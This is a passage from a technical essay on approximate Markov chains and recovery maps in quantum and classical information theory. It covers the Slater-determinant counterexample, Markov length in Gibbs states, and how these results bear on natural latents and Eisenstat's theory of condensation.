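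The proof considers a random choice between two states with the same BC part, with the choice recorded in A. Fawzi and Renner's theorem gives a good recovery operation for the combined state. That operation acts only on B, so it cannot use the record, and it must recover the two states well on average. This holds whatever the probabilities of the two states, and a convexity argument then yields one operation that works for all states with the same BC part.

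Later work wrote the operation explicitly as an average of versions of the Petz map in which the powers ½ and −½ gain imaginary parts, ±it/2, with a fixed weight for each value of t. For diagonal matrices the imaginary parts cancel, and the operation again redraws C from P(C|B).

The error bound also became stronger. Sutter states it as

I(A;C|B) ≥ D_M(ρ_ABC‖R(ρ_AB)),

where D_M is the largest relative entropy between the outcome probabilities of the two states under any single measurement. For ordinary variables the two sides are equal. One might hope to replace D_M with the full quantum relative entropy, which would be a closer match to the classical result, but this fails for some states even with the best recovery operation. Hirche (2018), in *From asymptotic hypothesis testing to entropy inequalities*, credits the first counterexample to Fawzi and Fawzi and adds others in which some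 of the systems are classical.

### A state far from every exact chain

Classically, redrawing C always produces an exact Markov chain, so a good repair implies that an exact chain is nearby. A good quantum repair does not imply this. The clearest example is the Slater determinant of d particles with d levels each. This state is an equal superposition of all the ways to give each particle a different level, with signs chosen so that swapping any two particles reverses the sign of the state.

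Sutter and Renner (2017), in *Necessary criterion for approximate recoverability*, explain why this state is a problem:

1. One particle shares 2 log₂ d bits with all the others together. The chain rule splits this amount into d−1 conditional mutual informations, one for each other particle. At least one of these terms is no larger than 2 log₂ d/(d−1), which tends to zero as d grows.
2. Take the two particles in that term as A and C, and the particles that the term conditions on as B. Any two particles of this system are strongly entangled, and their state has a trace distance of at least ½ from every separable state.
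3. In an exact chain, A and C would be separable. Discarding B cannot increase the trace distance, so the state of A, B and C is also at least ½ away from every exact chain.

The symmetry of the state allows an exact calculation. Any m of the particles have an entropy of log₂ (d choose m) bits. If d is even and B consists of d/2 − 1 particles, then

I(A;C|B) = 2 log₂(1 + 2/d),

which is about 5.8/d bits. Applying the Petz map gives a fidelity of exactly d/(d+2), so this state attains Fawzi and Renner's bound. The trace distance between the original state and the rebuilt one is 1 − (d/(d+2))², or about 4/d.

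| Levels per particle, d | I(A;C\|B) in bits | Trace distance to the rebuilt state | Trace distance to any exact chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.31 | at least 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.057 | 0.039 | at least 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.0058 | 0.0040 | at least 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000058 | 0.0000040 | at least 0.5 |

With 1,000 levels, the original and the repair differ by at most 0.4 percentage points on any measurement. Yet every exact chain differs from the original by at least 50 points on some measurement.

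An operation on B can make C entangled with A because, in the original state, A is already entangled with the particles in B. The Petz map adds one particle, C, to B and spreads this entanglement evenly over the enlarged group. The original particles in B become slightly less entangled with A, which accounts for the small error.

The example needs a large B. With 1,000 levels, B contains 499 particles and has an entropy of about 995 bits. For any fixed finite dimension, however, *Robustness of Fixed Points of Quantum Channels and Application to Approximate Quantum Markov Chains* (Salzmann, Bergh and Datta, 2024) proves that the distance to the nearest exact chain tends to zero as I(A;C|B) does. The reason is compactness. If the errors in a sequence of states tend to zero, some subsequence converges to a state with zero error, which is an exact chain, so the sequence cannot stay a fixed distance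 from every exact chain.

That argument gives no rate. Salzmann and colleagues leave proving a bound of the form c × (dimension)^b × I^a as an open problem. They rule out one way of proving it, by making small changes to both the state and the recovery operation until the recovery is exact. Their counterexample, which is essentially classical, does not rule out the bound itself, because the nearest exact chain might have a completely different recovery operation.

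Relative entropy is no better. Ibinson, Linden and Winter found in *Robustness of quantum Markov chains* that the relative entropy to the nearest exact chain is never less than I(A;C|B) and can be much larger. Any upper bound in terms of I(A;C|B) would have to be nonlinear and contain the logarithm of at least one of the dimensions.

A guarantee about what one can do with a system may survive approximation even when a guarantee about the system's form does not. For quantum chains, the guarantee about what one can do has a bound that holds in every dimension, while the guarantee about form weakens as the dimension grows.

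### Good recovery with a large conditional mutual information

Small conditional mutual information is sufficient for a good repair but not necessary. For example, A and C could be the earlier pair of million-bit blocks that match 0.1% of the time, with B constant. Redrawing C independently of A then changes no event's probability by more than 0.001, even though I(A;C|B) is 999.99 bits.

A converse must therefore include the dimension. If some repair has a trace distance of Δ from the original, Sutter and Renner derive

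I(A;C|B) ≤ 2Δ log₂(dim A) + (1+Δ) h(Δ/(1+Δ))

from the continuity of conditional entropy. *A Unified Framework for Locally Stable Phases* (2026) has a version with the smaller of two dimensions, that of C and that of A and B together. This helps when C may be unboundedly large.

In the example with matching blocks, redrawing C is a good repair in probability but a bad one in bits, because its error in bits always equals I(A;C|B). Sutter and Renner found a classical example where a different repair is good in bits as well. In their example, A is a block of a million random bits. B is a copy of A with probability ½ and otherwise an independent random block, and C is independently generated from A in the same way. I(A;C|B) is then about 250,000 bits.

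Redrawing C from B does badly because it almost never produces the case in which C matches A and B does not. This case has a probability of 25%. A better repair is to choose at random between three actions:

- With probability 25%, keep B and copy it into C.
- With probability 37.5%, keep B and fill C with random bits.
- With probability 37.5%, move the contents of B to C and fill B with random bits.

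The relative entropy between the original distribution and this repair is only 0.31 bits. Some events change in probability by 25 percentage points, but the error doesn't grow with the length of the blocks. The Petz map, which here just redraws C, can therefore be far from the best repair even for ordinary variables.

The improvement comes entirely from overwriting B. Sutter and Renner's necessary condition includes a term for this disturbance:

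I(A;C|B) ≤ D(ρ_ABC‖R(ρ_AB)) + Λmax.

Λmax measures how far ρ_AB is from the nearest state of A and B that is left unchanged by R's effect on B alone. The measure is the *max-relative entropy*, which for ordinary probability distributions is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two probabilities of any outcome. In the example, the repair's effect on B leaves the joint distribution of A and B unchanged only if B is random and independent of A, so Λmax is about 999,999 bits. The condition holds, but by a very wide margin.

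If R leaves ρ_AB unchanged, Λmax is zero and the relative entropy is at least I(A;C|B). Sutter and Renner call such operations "read only" and show that their output is always an exact Markov chain. Every read-only repair of the Slater determinant therefore misses by at least ½. The Petz map can do better only because it disturbs B slightly.

### What carries over to latents

For two observables, all three stochastic conditions on a natural latent are statements about classical recovery:

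| Condition | Lost part | Rebuilt from | Error in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | X2 | Λ | I(X1;X2\|Λ) |
| Redundancy | Λ | X1 | I(Λ;X2\|X1) |
| Redundancy | Λ | X2 | I(Λ;X1\|X2) |

The correspondence here is exact, and none of the errors needs a correction for the size of the observables. Latents are ordinary variables, so the gap in the quantum example has no counterpart for any single condition. Fawzi and Renner show that if B is an ordinary variable, redrawing C separately for each value of B produces an exact chain with a relative entropy of I(A;C|B), even if A and C are quantum systems.

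However, the recovery theorems do not imply that Alice and Bob will choose the same mediator, because any mediator is enough to rebuild X2, even a copy of X1. Agreement between them also requires redundancy.

A natural latent must also satisfy all three conditions at once. Repairing one can damage another, as the failure of the resampling lemma showed, so it is not obvious that an approximate natural latent has an exact one nearby.

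For two observables and a deterministic latent Γ, it does, if one measures closeness by probabilities. Let m be the mediation error and r1 and r2 the redundancy errors. The construction takes two steps:

1. Redraw X2 from Γ alone. This changes no event's probability by more than 0.59√m.
2. Discard every outcome in which the best guess of Γ from X1 or from X2 is wrong. These outcomes have a total probability of at most (r1 + r2)/2, and removing them changes no event's probability by more than that.

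In the remaining distribution, X1 and X2 are independent given Γ, and each determines Γ exactly. The total change is at most 0.59√m + (r1 + r2)/2, whatever the size of the observables. If the latent is noisy, Lorell's theorem first replaces it with a deterministic one, with a total error at most 96 times larger.

A distribution can be close to an exact structure in the probability of every event but far from it in relative entropy. The earlier million-bit blocks that match 99.9% of the time have a latent with a total error of only 0.023 bits, and perfect copying, which has an exact latent, changes the probability of any event by at most 0.001. But every pair of block values has positive probability, and an exact latent that isn't constant would rule some pairs out, making the relative entropy infinite. A constant latent would make the blocks independent. The relative entropy from the true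 distribution to any distribution with an exact natural latent is therefore at least I(X1;X2), or about 999,000 bits.

With many observables, even closeness in probability can fail. Suppose 1,000 observables are copies of one fair bit, and each copy is independently wrong 1% of the time. The bit mediates exactly, and a single copy leaves only 0.081 bits of uncertainty about it. By the bound for strong redundancy, any exact mediator Bob chooses also leaves at most 0.081 bits of uncertainty about the bit, and adding more copies does not weaken this guarantee.

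An exact latent with strong redundancy would require every observable to reveal the bit without error, but here about ten of the 1,000 copies are usually wrong. The only other option is a constant latent, which requires all the copies to be independent. No distribution of independent copies is close to the true one, because independent copies cannot be mostly zeros half the time and mostly ones the other half. Every distribution with an exact strongly redundant latent therefore assigns some event a probability that differs from the true one by almost ½ or more. As in the quantum example, the usable guarantee still holds even though the exact structure is far away.

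## Rebuilding a system of many parts

The recovery theorems bound the error from restoring one lost part. Rebuilding a large system takes many such steps, and each step starts from parts that earlier steps restored imperfectly. The accuracy of the rebuilt system depends on how small each error can be and how the errors accumulate.

### How the errors add up

Suppose the variables X1, X2, ... lie along a line. To rebuild them, draw X1 and X2 from their true joint distribution, then draw each further variable given only the one before it. Let P be the true distribution and Q the rebuilt one. The logarithm in D(P‖Q) splits into one term per step, and the average of each term is that step's own error:

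D(P‖Q) = Σ I(Xi+1; X1, ..., Xi−1|Xi).

If each of n steps has an error of at most ε bits, the total is at most nε bits. By Pinsker's inequality, no event's probability then changes by more than

√(nε ln 2 / 2).

A better proof could not remove the √n from the bound. Suppose each variable is a fair bit that matches the bit two places back with probability (1 + δ)/2 and is independent of the bit in between. The rebuild produces independent fair bits, with an error of about 0.72δ² bits per step. In the rebuilt line, matches between bits two places apart outnumber mismatches with probability one half. When δ√n is small, that probability is about 0.4δ√n higher in the true line, which is 80% of the bound.

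For quantum systems, the simplest argument adds trace distances instead of relative entropies:

1. If a recovery operation receives the true state of the parts so far, its output is within √(ε ln 2) of the true state with one more part.
2. In practice it receives the rebuilt state. No physical operation can increase the trace distance between two states, so the error already present does not grow.
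3. By the triangle inequality, each step therefore adds at most √(ε ln 2), and n steps add at most n√(ε ln 2).

Suppose there are n = 1,000 steps and no event's probability may change by more than 0.01. The classical bound allows 2 × 0.01²/(1,000 ln 2), or 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ bits per step. The quantum bound allows (0.01/1,000)²/ln 2, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits per step, which is stricter by a factor of 2n, or 2,000.

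### Better quantum bounds

In *Quantum Approximate Markov Chains are Thermal*, Kato and Brandão (2016) proved a result for quantum chains in which the relative entropies do add up. They compare the true state ρ with σ, the state of maximum entropy among the states that agree with ρ on every neighbouring pair of parts. By strong subadditivity, the entropy of σ is at most a sum that involves only these pairs. This sum exceeds the entropy of ρ by at most ε per step. The relative entropy from ρ to σ equals the difference between their entropies, so it is at most nε. The quantum form of Pinsker's inequality, which Rubboli and colleagues review, has the same constant as the classical one, so the trace distance between ρ and σ is at most √(nε ln 2 / 2).

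For ordinary variables, σ is exactly the chain Q. For quantum systems, the theorem shows that the neighbouring pairs nearly determine the whole, but it does not provide a step-by-step repair.

*Recoverability in quantum information theory* (2015) gives a lower bound on how well one shared system C can restore many parts in turn. The squared fidelity between the original and restored states is at least 2^(−I), where I is the total correlation of the parts given C. I is the quantum version of mediation error, with C as the latent. If each of the n parts adds at most ε to I, the trace distance between the two states is at most √(nε ln 2).

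In a chain, each step relies on the part that the previous step produced, so this theorem does not apply directly. But a short extension of Sutter's proof of the one-step theorem covers chains. The explicit recovery operation applies a version of the Petz map set by a random number t. Sutter derives its error bound from an inequality for the trace of a product of four matrices, and he proves the inequality for any number of matrices. Adding two matrices for each extra step gives

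Σ I(Ai+1; A1, ..., Ai−1|Ai) ≥ D_M(ρ‖σ'),

where σ' is the state that results from using the same random t at every step. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the outcomes of the best measurement then gives the classical bound again. A quantum chain of 1,000 steps therefore also needs only 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ bits per step, provided that the steps share t.

### The Markov length

Such small errors are attainable because in many physical systems, the conditional mutual information between two regions A and C falls exponentially with the width w of the region B that separates them:

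I(A;C|B) ≤ K e^(−w/ξ).

*Stability of mixed-state phases under weak decoherence* (2025) calls the length ξ the *Markov length*.

For example, let A and C be exact copies of one fair bit, and let B contain w noisy copies, each wrong with probability p. A and C share whatever uncertainty about the bit remains given B. This uncertainty decays as w grows, with a Markov length of −1/ln(2√(p(1−p))), measured in copies. The length is 2 copies for p = 0.1, 49 for p = 0.4, and about 5,000 for p = 0.49. It diverges as p approaches one half because inferring the bit takes more and more copies.

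We can use this decay by rebuilding the system in blocks of width w, so that the previous block always separates the new block from everything earlier. The table shows the width needed to keep the total change in any probability below 0.01 when K is 1 bit.

| Steps | Bits per step, if errors grow like √n | Width | Bits per step, if errors grow like n | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 15ξ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 23ξ |
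| 1,000,000 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 22ξ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 36ξ |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 29ξ | 1.4 × 10⁻²² | 50ξ |

The width grows in proportion to log n under either bound, so the better bound saves less than half of it.

### Thermal states in one dimension

A system in thermal equilibrium is in a *Gibbs state*. In a classical Gibbs state, each configuration has a probability proportional to e^(−E/T), where E is its energy and T is the temperature. In quantum theory, a matrix H, the *Hamiltonian*, replaces E.

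If the energy of a classical system is a sum of terms that each involve only nearby variables, the two sides of a wide enough separating region are exactly independent given that region. This is part of the Hammersley–Clifford theorem. Yang (2026) points out in *Improved estimate of local Markovianity for quantum Gibbs states* that it remains true even at a phase transition. Distant parts of the system may then be strongly correlated, but only through the variables between them. This exact independence also holds for quantum systems if the terms of the Hamiltonian commute. If they don't, some conditional mutual information between the two sides usually remains.

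For quantum chains with short-range interactions, Kato and Brandão proved that this remainder is at most about e^(−c√w) at any positive temperature, with a constant c that shrinks rapidly as the temperature falls. A width proportional to log² n is therefore enough. They also showed how to prepare the state of the whole chain in two rounds, first preparing separate segments and then filling the gaps between them. Each operation acts on about log² n sites. According to Yang, Kuwahara later improved the decay to e^(−cw), which reduces the necessary width to log n.

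### Two and three dimensions

Chen and Rouzé (2025), in *Quantum Gibbs states are locally Markovian*, proved exponential decay in any dimension and at any positive temperature, but with a prefactor that grows exponentially with the size of the smaller of the two regions. Their repair of a lost region works like letting it cool back to equilibrium:

1. Fill the region with random qubits.
2. Simulate thermal dynamics that update only this region, and stop at a random time. The remaining error falls like a power of the maximum running time, but grows exponentially with the number of sites in the region.
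3. Ignore everything beyond a distance w. This costs little, because influences spread through the system at a limited speed.

The error does not depend on the size of the rest of the system, so a small damaged patch in an infinite material is as easy to repair as one in a small sample. If n well-separated patches are damaged, their repairs don't interfere and the errors add. At any temperature, a repair width proportional to the patch size plus log n therefore restores the whole state.

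Rebuilding a system from nothing is harder, because the surroundings of each patch are missing too. In a magnet at low temperature, most spins point the same way. A damaged patch can be matched to its neighbours, but patches prepared separately would each point in a random direction. Chen and Rouzé therefore also assume that correlations decay with distance, even in parts cut out of the system. They can then build the state from patches with about e^(log^D n) operations in D dimensions. *Polylog-depth Quantum Thermal Simulation via Local Recovery Channels* (2026) reduces this to roughly n operations, up to powers of log n, in a number of layers that grows like a power of log n. This result also covers the error of the whole state, and it too relies on further assumptions about the system.

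Yang's paper presents results found by the language model GPT-6 Astra Pro. They replace the size of the region in the exponent with the size of its boundary. For a cube of 100 × 100 × 100 sites, the size in the exponent falls from 1,000,000 to 60,000. The necessary separation still grows with the boundary, so the guarantee is not yet useful for two large regions.

At high temperature, the exponential prefactor disappears. *Clustering of Conditional Mutual Information via Quantum Belief-Propagation Channels* (2025) proves that the repair error decays like e^(−cw^(1/(D+3))) with a prefactor that depends only on the boundary. *A Dobrushin condition for quantum Markov chains* (2025) shows that the conditional mutual information decays exponentially, with a prefactor proportional to the product of the two regions' sizes.

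These results require A, B and C to make up the entire system. On a line, this requirement is not a restriction, because the parts not yet built belong to C, and discarding part of C cannot increase I(A;C|B). But in a plane, a patch-by-patch rebuild can leave gaps in B, the region that separates A from C, and discarding part of B can increase I(A;C|B).

Kim, Yang and Lee (2026) remove this restriction in *High-temperature Gibbs states are uniformly Markovian and trivial*. They prove exponential decay for any three separate regions, with a prefactor proportional to the smaller boundary. They write the quantum state as a mixture of unentangled states, each with a positive probability, and apply classical methods to the probabilities. For a chain of qubits with interactions between neighbours, their constants imply that separating regions of fewer than 20 sites are enough for 1,000 steps.

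But their theorem applies only to extremely hot systems. For qubits that interact in pairs, their formula requires a temperature about 100,000 times the maximum interaction energy at any one site. The true threshold may be far lower, since they say their related threshold for the absence of entanglement is not tight.

Long-range interactions weaken the guarantees further. Yang considers interactions that fall off as a power ζ of distance in D dimensions. The next table compares the widths needed to keep the total error fixed as n grows, for different rates of decay.

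| Decay of conditional mutual information | Width needed for n steps | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Zero beyond the interaction range | Constant | Classical systems and commuting Hamiltonians |
| e^(−w/ξ) | log n | Quantum chains at any positive temperature, and hot systems in any dimension |
| w^(−ν) | n^(1/ν) | Power-law interactions with ζ above 2D |
| (log w)^(−b) | Exponential in n^(1/b) | Power-law interactions with ζ between D and 2D |

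In the last row, b lies between 3 and 5. If b is 4 and the prefactor is 1, an error of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ bits requires a width of about 5 × 10¹⁸ sites. These rates are only upper bounds, so the error may decay much faster in real systems.

### Noise and critical points

At the critical temperature of the two-dimensional Ising model, a standard model of a magnet, correlations between spins decay only as a power of distance. The model is still exactly Markov if every spin in the separating region is known. If none of them is known, B is empty and the conditional mutual information becomes ordinary mutual information. Kim and colleagues point out that this mutual information cannot decay exponentially at the critical point, so their theorem could not hold at every temperature.

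Noisy measurements can cause similar problems. *Conditional Mutual Information and Information-Theoretic Phases of Decohered Gibbs States* (2025) proves that for classical systems at high temperature, independent noise in each variable leaves the Markov length finite. At low temperature, it finds systems in which noise lets distant regions share information that the noisy region between them does not account for. A model can therefore be exactly Markov in its true variables but far from Markov in an observer's noisy measurements of them.

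*Universal Scaling of Conditional Mutual Information in Classical Stochastic Dynamics* (2026) reports that the Markov length diverges at transitions between phases of noisy systems. It attributes this to the need to infer collectively from larger and larger regions, much as inferring a bit can take more and more noisy copies. If the length stays finite while noise acts, a short sequence of nearly local operations can undo the noise's effect. A width proportional to log n is no longer enough when the length diverges.

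### Every region right, or the whole right

A global guarantee limits the error of the whole system, while a local one limits the error of each small region. In the classical rebuild, every neighbouring pair has exactly the right joint distribution, because the procedure uses that distribution. A window of k consecutive variables contains k−2 of the errors, so the relative entropy for the window is at most (k−2)ε, however long the line is.

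In the example of bits that tend to match the bit two places back, suppose ε is 0.0001 bits and there are a million steps. No event that involves only three neighbouring bits changes in probability by more than 0.6 percentage points. But counting the matches along the whole line is enough to tell the true system from the rebuilt one almost with certainty. The rebuilt system is still good enough for predicting average properties. For example, if the energy is a sum of terms that each depend on a few neighbouring variables, the error in the energy per variable stays small for any n, although the error in the total can grow in proportion to n.

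Two systems can match exactly on every small region and still be perfectly distinguishable as a whole. For example, one source might produce random bit strings that always contain an even number of ones, and another might produce strings that always contain an odd number. If any one bit is missing, nobody can tell the sources apart, but they never produce the same complete string. Kato and Brandão give a quantum example, an equal superposition of the all-zeros and all-ones states of n qubits. Reversing the sign between the two terms produces a perfectly distinguishable state that looks the same on any n−1 qubits. In both examples, I(A;C|B) is 1 bit when the three regions cover the whole system, however wide B is.

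Systems with *topological order* behave similarly. They have several states that are perfectly distinguishable as a whole but look the same in any small region. Sutter and colleagues showed that the conditional mutual information around a closed loop can tend to zero as the system grows in at most one of these states. According to Kim and colleagues, this quantity can also fail to tend to zero at low positive temperatures in some models.

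When the conditional mutual information is small at every step along a line, local agreement implies global agreement. If two systems have the same neighbouring pairs and at most ε bits of conditional mutual information at each of n steps, each is within √(nε ln 2 / 2) of the same maximum-entropy state, so they are within twice that distance of each other. For 1,000 steps at 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ bits each, the probability of any event differs between the two systems by at most 0.02.

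Alice's guarantee for a latent with strong redundancy depends on only two observables, so local agreement between her model and Bob's is enough for it to hold. If Bob's model of a line of variables is a classical rebuild of hers, the two models agree exactly about any two neighbours, and to within (k−1)ε bits about two variables k places apart. For a given k, this bound does not grow with the length of the line. A latent with only weak redundancy, such as the majority of 1,001 coins, can depend on every variable, so guarantees for each small region may not constrain it at all.

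## Many shared concepts at once: the theory of condensation

A large system usually has many shared variables, each relevant to only some of the observables. In a photograph of a garden, one variable might describe the light, another the shape of a tree, and another a single branch. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem compares one pair of latents at a time, over observables chosen in advance. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, compares whole collections of latents at once.

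### One latent for each subset

A model in this theory has a latent YS for every nonempty subset S of the observables, though most of these latents are usually constants. S contains the observables to which YS is relevant. The post *condensation and relevance* compares this information to a card catalogue, which readers use to find the books they need for a particular question.

The model's one requirement is that each observable Xi be an exact function of the latents whose subsets contain i. Any noise must therefore be part of the latents, usually private ones that are relevant to a single observable.

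Suppose someone asks about a group G of observables and fetches every latent relevant to at least one of them. The *conditioned score* of G is the number of bits they have to read:

χ(G) = Σ H(YS|Y⊋S), summed over every S that overlaps G.

Y⊋S stands for all the latents whose subsets strictly contain S. Anyone who fetches YS also fetches these, so YS contributes to the score only the information it adds to them. The fetched latents determine the observables in G, so the score is at least the joint entropy H(XG). A *perfect condensation* reaches this minimum for every group.

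Ordinary compression only has to do well on the question about all the variables together. For example, take four weather reports, two from Paris (X1 and X2) and two from Rome (X3 and X4). Each report records whether it rained in its city and the result of its own coin flip. The two rain bits and the four flips are independent and fair. The table gives the conditioned scores, in bits, of three models that all store the coin flips privately.

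| Question about | Minimum | One latent per city | One latent for both cities | No shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| X1 and X2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| X1 and X3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All four | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Only the model with one latent per city is perfect. With a combined latent, people who ask about Paris also have to read about Rome, and with no shared latents, people read the same rain bit twice.

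### Exact agreement

Eisenstat's Theorem 5.10 gives two conditions that together are equivalent to perfect condensation:

- Any single observable in S determines YS.
- Given the latents with larger subsets containing S, YS is independent of every other latent whose subset is not contained in S.

Suppose Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations of the same observables, with latents ZS for Alice and YS for Bob. Y⊇S consists of YS and all of Bob's latents for larger subsets containing S, and Z⊇S is defined likewise for Alice. Then Z⊇S and Y⊇S determine each other for every S (Theorem 5.15).

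The theorem has to include the latents above because individual latents need not match. For example, all four reports could also contain another fair bit, which records whether the day is a public holiday. Alice stores the Paris rain bit as her Paris latent, while Bob stores whether the rain bit equals the holiday bit. Both models are perfect, since anyone who reads Bob's Paris latent also reads the holiday bit and can work out whether it rained. But Bob's Paris latent alone contains no information about the rain.

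The exact result for natural latents is a special case. If a model has one latent for all the observables and otherwise only private ones, no latent is above the shared one, so Alice's and Bob's shared latents must determine each other directly.

### The terms in the approximate theorem

Theorem 6.8 covers imperfect models. One can derive its bound, a sum of two kinds of error, by applying the two-variable theorem repeatedly. Let Z be any of Alice's latents, or any collection of them, and let G1, ..., Gk be groups of observables, which may overlap. Let Y[G1] be all of Bob's latents relevant to at least one observable in G1, and Y[G1,G2] be those relevant to at least one observable in each of G1 and G2.

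1. Y[G1] determines the observables in G1, so it leaves at most H(Z|XG1) bits of uncertainty about Z. Similarly, Y[G2] leaves at most H(Z|XG2).
2. Apply the two-variable theorem with Y[G1] and Y[G2] in place of the observables and their common part, Y[G1,G2], in place of the mediator. The uncertainty about Z given the common part is at most the two errors from the first step plus I(Y[G1];Y[G2]|Y[G1,G2]).
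3. Combine the result with G3 in the same way, and continue until only latents relevant to all k groups are left.

This gives

H(Z|Y[G1,...,Gk]) ≤ Σ H(Z|XGj) + Σ I(Y[G1,...,Gj−1]; Y[Gj] | Y[G1,...,Gj]),

where j runs from 1 to k in the first sum and from 2 to k in the second.

The first sum contains k reconstruction errors, which measure how well each group of observables reveals Alice's latent. The second contains k−1 independence errors, which measure the dependence between Bob's latents that their common part does not explain. As before, Alice needs redundancy and Bob needs mediation. Together, the sums have 2k−1 terms.

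For the weather reports, suppose X2 gets the rain in Paris wrong 1% of the time. Bob's Paris latent is the rain according to X1, and Alice's is the rain according to X2. With X1 and X2 as the two groups, the bound has three terms. One is the 0.081 bits of uncertainty that X1 leaves about Alice's latent, and the other two are zero. The bound is therefore 0.081 bits, which is also the true uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's.

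Treating every observable in S as its own group keeps only the latents whose subsets contain all of S, as in the exact theorem. If both models are perfect, every term is zero, which proves Theorem 5.15. But if S has 1,000 observables and each term is 0.01 bits, the 1,999 terms add up to about 20 bits, so a better bound requires fewer groups.

### Converting to and from natural latents

A model is an ε-approximate condensation if every conditioned score is within ε bits of its minimum. The excess for a group G is the sum of two nonnegative terms. The first is H(Y[G]|XG), the uncertainty about the fetched latents that remains given the observables in G. The second is the relative entropy between the true distribution of those latents and one in which each depends only on the latents above it.

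A natural latent with strong redundancy converts easily into a condensation. The natural latent serves as the latent for all n observables, a copy of each observable serves as its private latent, and all other latents are constant. If the mediation error and the deterministic redundancy errors are at most ε, every conditioned score is within 2ε of its minimum for any n.

In the other direction, an ε-approximate condensation gives a natural latent with weak redundancy for any chosen set of observables. This natural latent consists of all the latent variables in the model that are relevant to at least two of those observables. If one observable is missing, each of these variables is still relevant to another, so the redundancy errors are at most ε. The mediation error is also at most ε. The conversion therefore doesn't increase the error, but comparing two such natural latents with the theorem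 for weak redundancy multiplies the errors by roughly the number of observables.

Strong redundancy needs an extra assumption. For a set of k observables, take only the latents that are relevant to all k. Suppose they leave δ bits of uncertainty about the latents relevant to at least two. The redundancy errors are still at most ε, but the mediation error can be as large as

ε + (k−1)δ.

The factor of k−1 is nearly unavoidable, because a flag with δ bits of entropy that appears in all but one of the k observables contributes (k−2)δ bits of total correlation. A little lower-level structure can therefore spoil a natural latent over a large set. For the two Paris reports, δ is zero and the rain bit is an exact natural latent. For all four reports, δ is 2 bits because the two rain bits lie below the top level.

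A latent with only weak redundancy may not give a good condensation. If the shared latent for 1,000 machine records is the full list of their rare failures, answering a question about one machine takes 11.4 bits instead of 0.0114. If the shared latent for 1,001 fair coins is their majority, answering a question about one coin takes almost 2 bits instead of 1. Both latents pass the test of leaving out one observable, but they do poorly on the conditioned score because it includes questions about single observables.

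### Allowing latents that need many observations

The conditioned score also rules out some useful latents for the same reason. According to *condensation and relevance*, a series of flips of one coin has a single shared latent, the coin's bias. But if every bias is equally likely at first, a model with this latent is far from perfect, and a model without it also does badly on some questions. Rounding the bias to 16 equally likely values adds 3.7 bits to the score for a question about one flip, because one flip gives so little information about the bias. Leaving the bias out adds only 0.08 bits for a question about two flips, but 274 bits for a question about 1,000.

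The post describes a related problem in the version of the theory that uses strings instead of random variables. A single flip takes a full bit to write down, however biased the coin is, so storing the bias saves nothing unless each observable contains several flips. The post calls this need for grouping "an unfortunate blemish".

Eisenstat's 2026 definition of *almost perfect condensation* avoids it by letting a latent depend on many observables for its reconstruction. The definition has three conditions, with constants m, r and ε:

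- At most m of the latents are not constant.
- Any group that contains more than r of the observables in S reveals Y⊇S to within ε bits.
- Take any two collections of latents such that each collection includes everything above its members. Given the latents that the collections have in common, they share at most ε bits.

The second condition limits reconstruction errors and the third limits independence errors, so every term in the approximate theorem is at most ε if the groups are large enough. The remaining question is how many groups are needed.

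Suppose Alice's latent belongs to the subset S. Any latent of Bob's that is irrelevant to more than r of the observables in S is unwanted, because it covers too little of S to count as part of the same concept. For each unwanted latent YT, take all the observables outside T as a group. This group still contains more than r observables from S, so it reveals Alice's latent to within ε. YT is irrelevant to the group, so it drops out of the bound. Removing q unwanted latents therefore takes q groups, and Bob's remaining latents determine Alice's to within

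qε + (q−1)ε = (2q−1)ε.

The number of observables does not appear. If one unwanted latent's subset lies inside another's, they drop out together, so only the larger one counts towards q.

A system with noise in every observable has at least n private latents, so m is at least n. Two disjoint groups, each with more than r observables from S, are enough to remove all the private latents however large n is, because each private latent is relevant to at most one of the two groups.

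As a test case, suppose there are 20 dice, each equally likely to be fair or heavily loaded in a known way. Someone rolls every pair 100 times and records only the sums. The 190 pairs give 19,000 observables, and each die affects 1,900 of them. One sum reveals little about either die, but several hundred sums with different partners reveal a die's type almost with certainty. Let r be 800. Alice's latent is the type of die 1, and the unwanted latents are the types of the other 19 dice and the private noise in each sum.

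| Groups | Reconstruction errors | Independence errors | Bound if each error is at most 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sum involving die 1 separately | 1,900 | 1,899 | None, because one sum reveals too little |
| All the sums except those involving one other die, for each of the 19 | 19 | 18 | 0.37 |
| Sums of die 1 with dice 2–10, and sums of die 1 with dice 11–20 | 2 | 1 | 0.03 |

In the second row, the 19 groups also remove the private latents, because every sum involves at least one die other than die 1. In the third row, each of the other 19 dice affects only one of the two groups, so a single merger removes all of them and all the noise. Rolling each pair 1,000 times would increase the number of observables to 190,000 without adding a term to either bound. More dice would add terms to the 19-group bound, but two groups would still be enough.

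This doesn't remove every dependence on the size of the system. ε limits the total error, which can still grow with the size of a uniform material. Leaving a gap between the groups may help, since latents relevant only to the gap no longer contribute. The error from rounding a continuous parameter also remains, and it would appear here if the dice could be loaded to any degree.

A low conditioned score is a stricter requirement than almost perfect condensation, apart from the limit on the number of latents. If every score is within ε of its minimum, the reconstruction condition (with r = 0) and the independence condition both hold with the same ε. The converse requires each group to reveal every latent relevant to it, and even then the scores may exceed their minimum by up to (2m−1)ε.

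### When latents match one to one

The bound determines Alice's latent from a collection of Bob's latents, and several latents in that collection may nearly cover S. Matching latents one-to-one requires their subsets to be clearly different. A model is *well-separated* if, for any two of its latents that are not both private, at least one of the two subsets contains more than r observables that the other lacks.

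Eisenstat describes three levels of agreement between two almost perfect condensations. If both models are well-separated, their latents should match one to one. If only one is, the latents of the other should fall into sets that each match one latent of the well-separated model. If neither is, each latent is still determined by a small set of latents from the other model.

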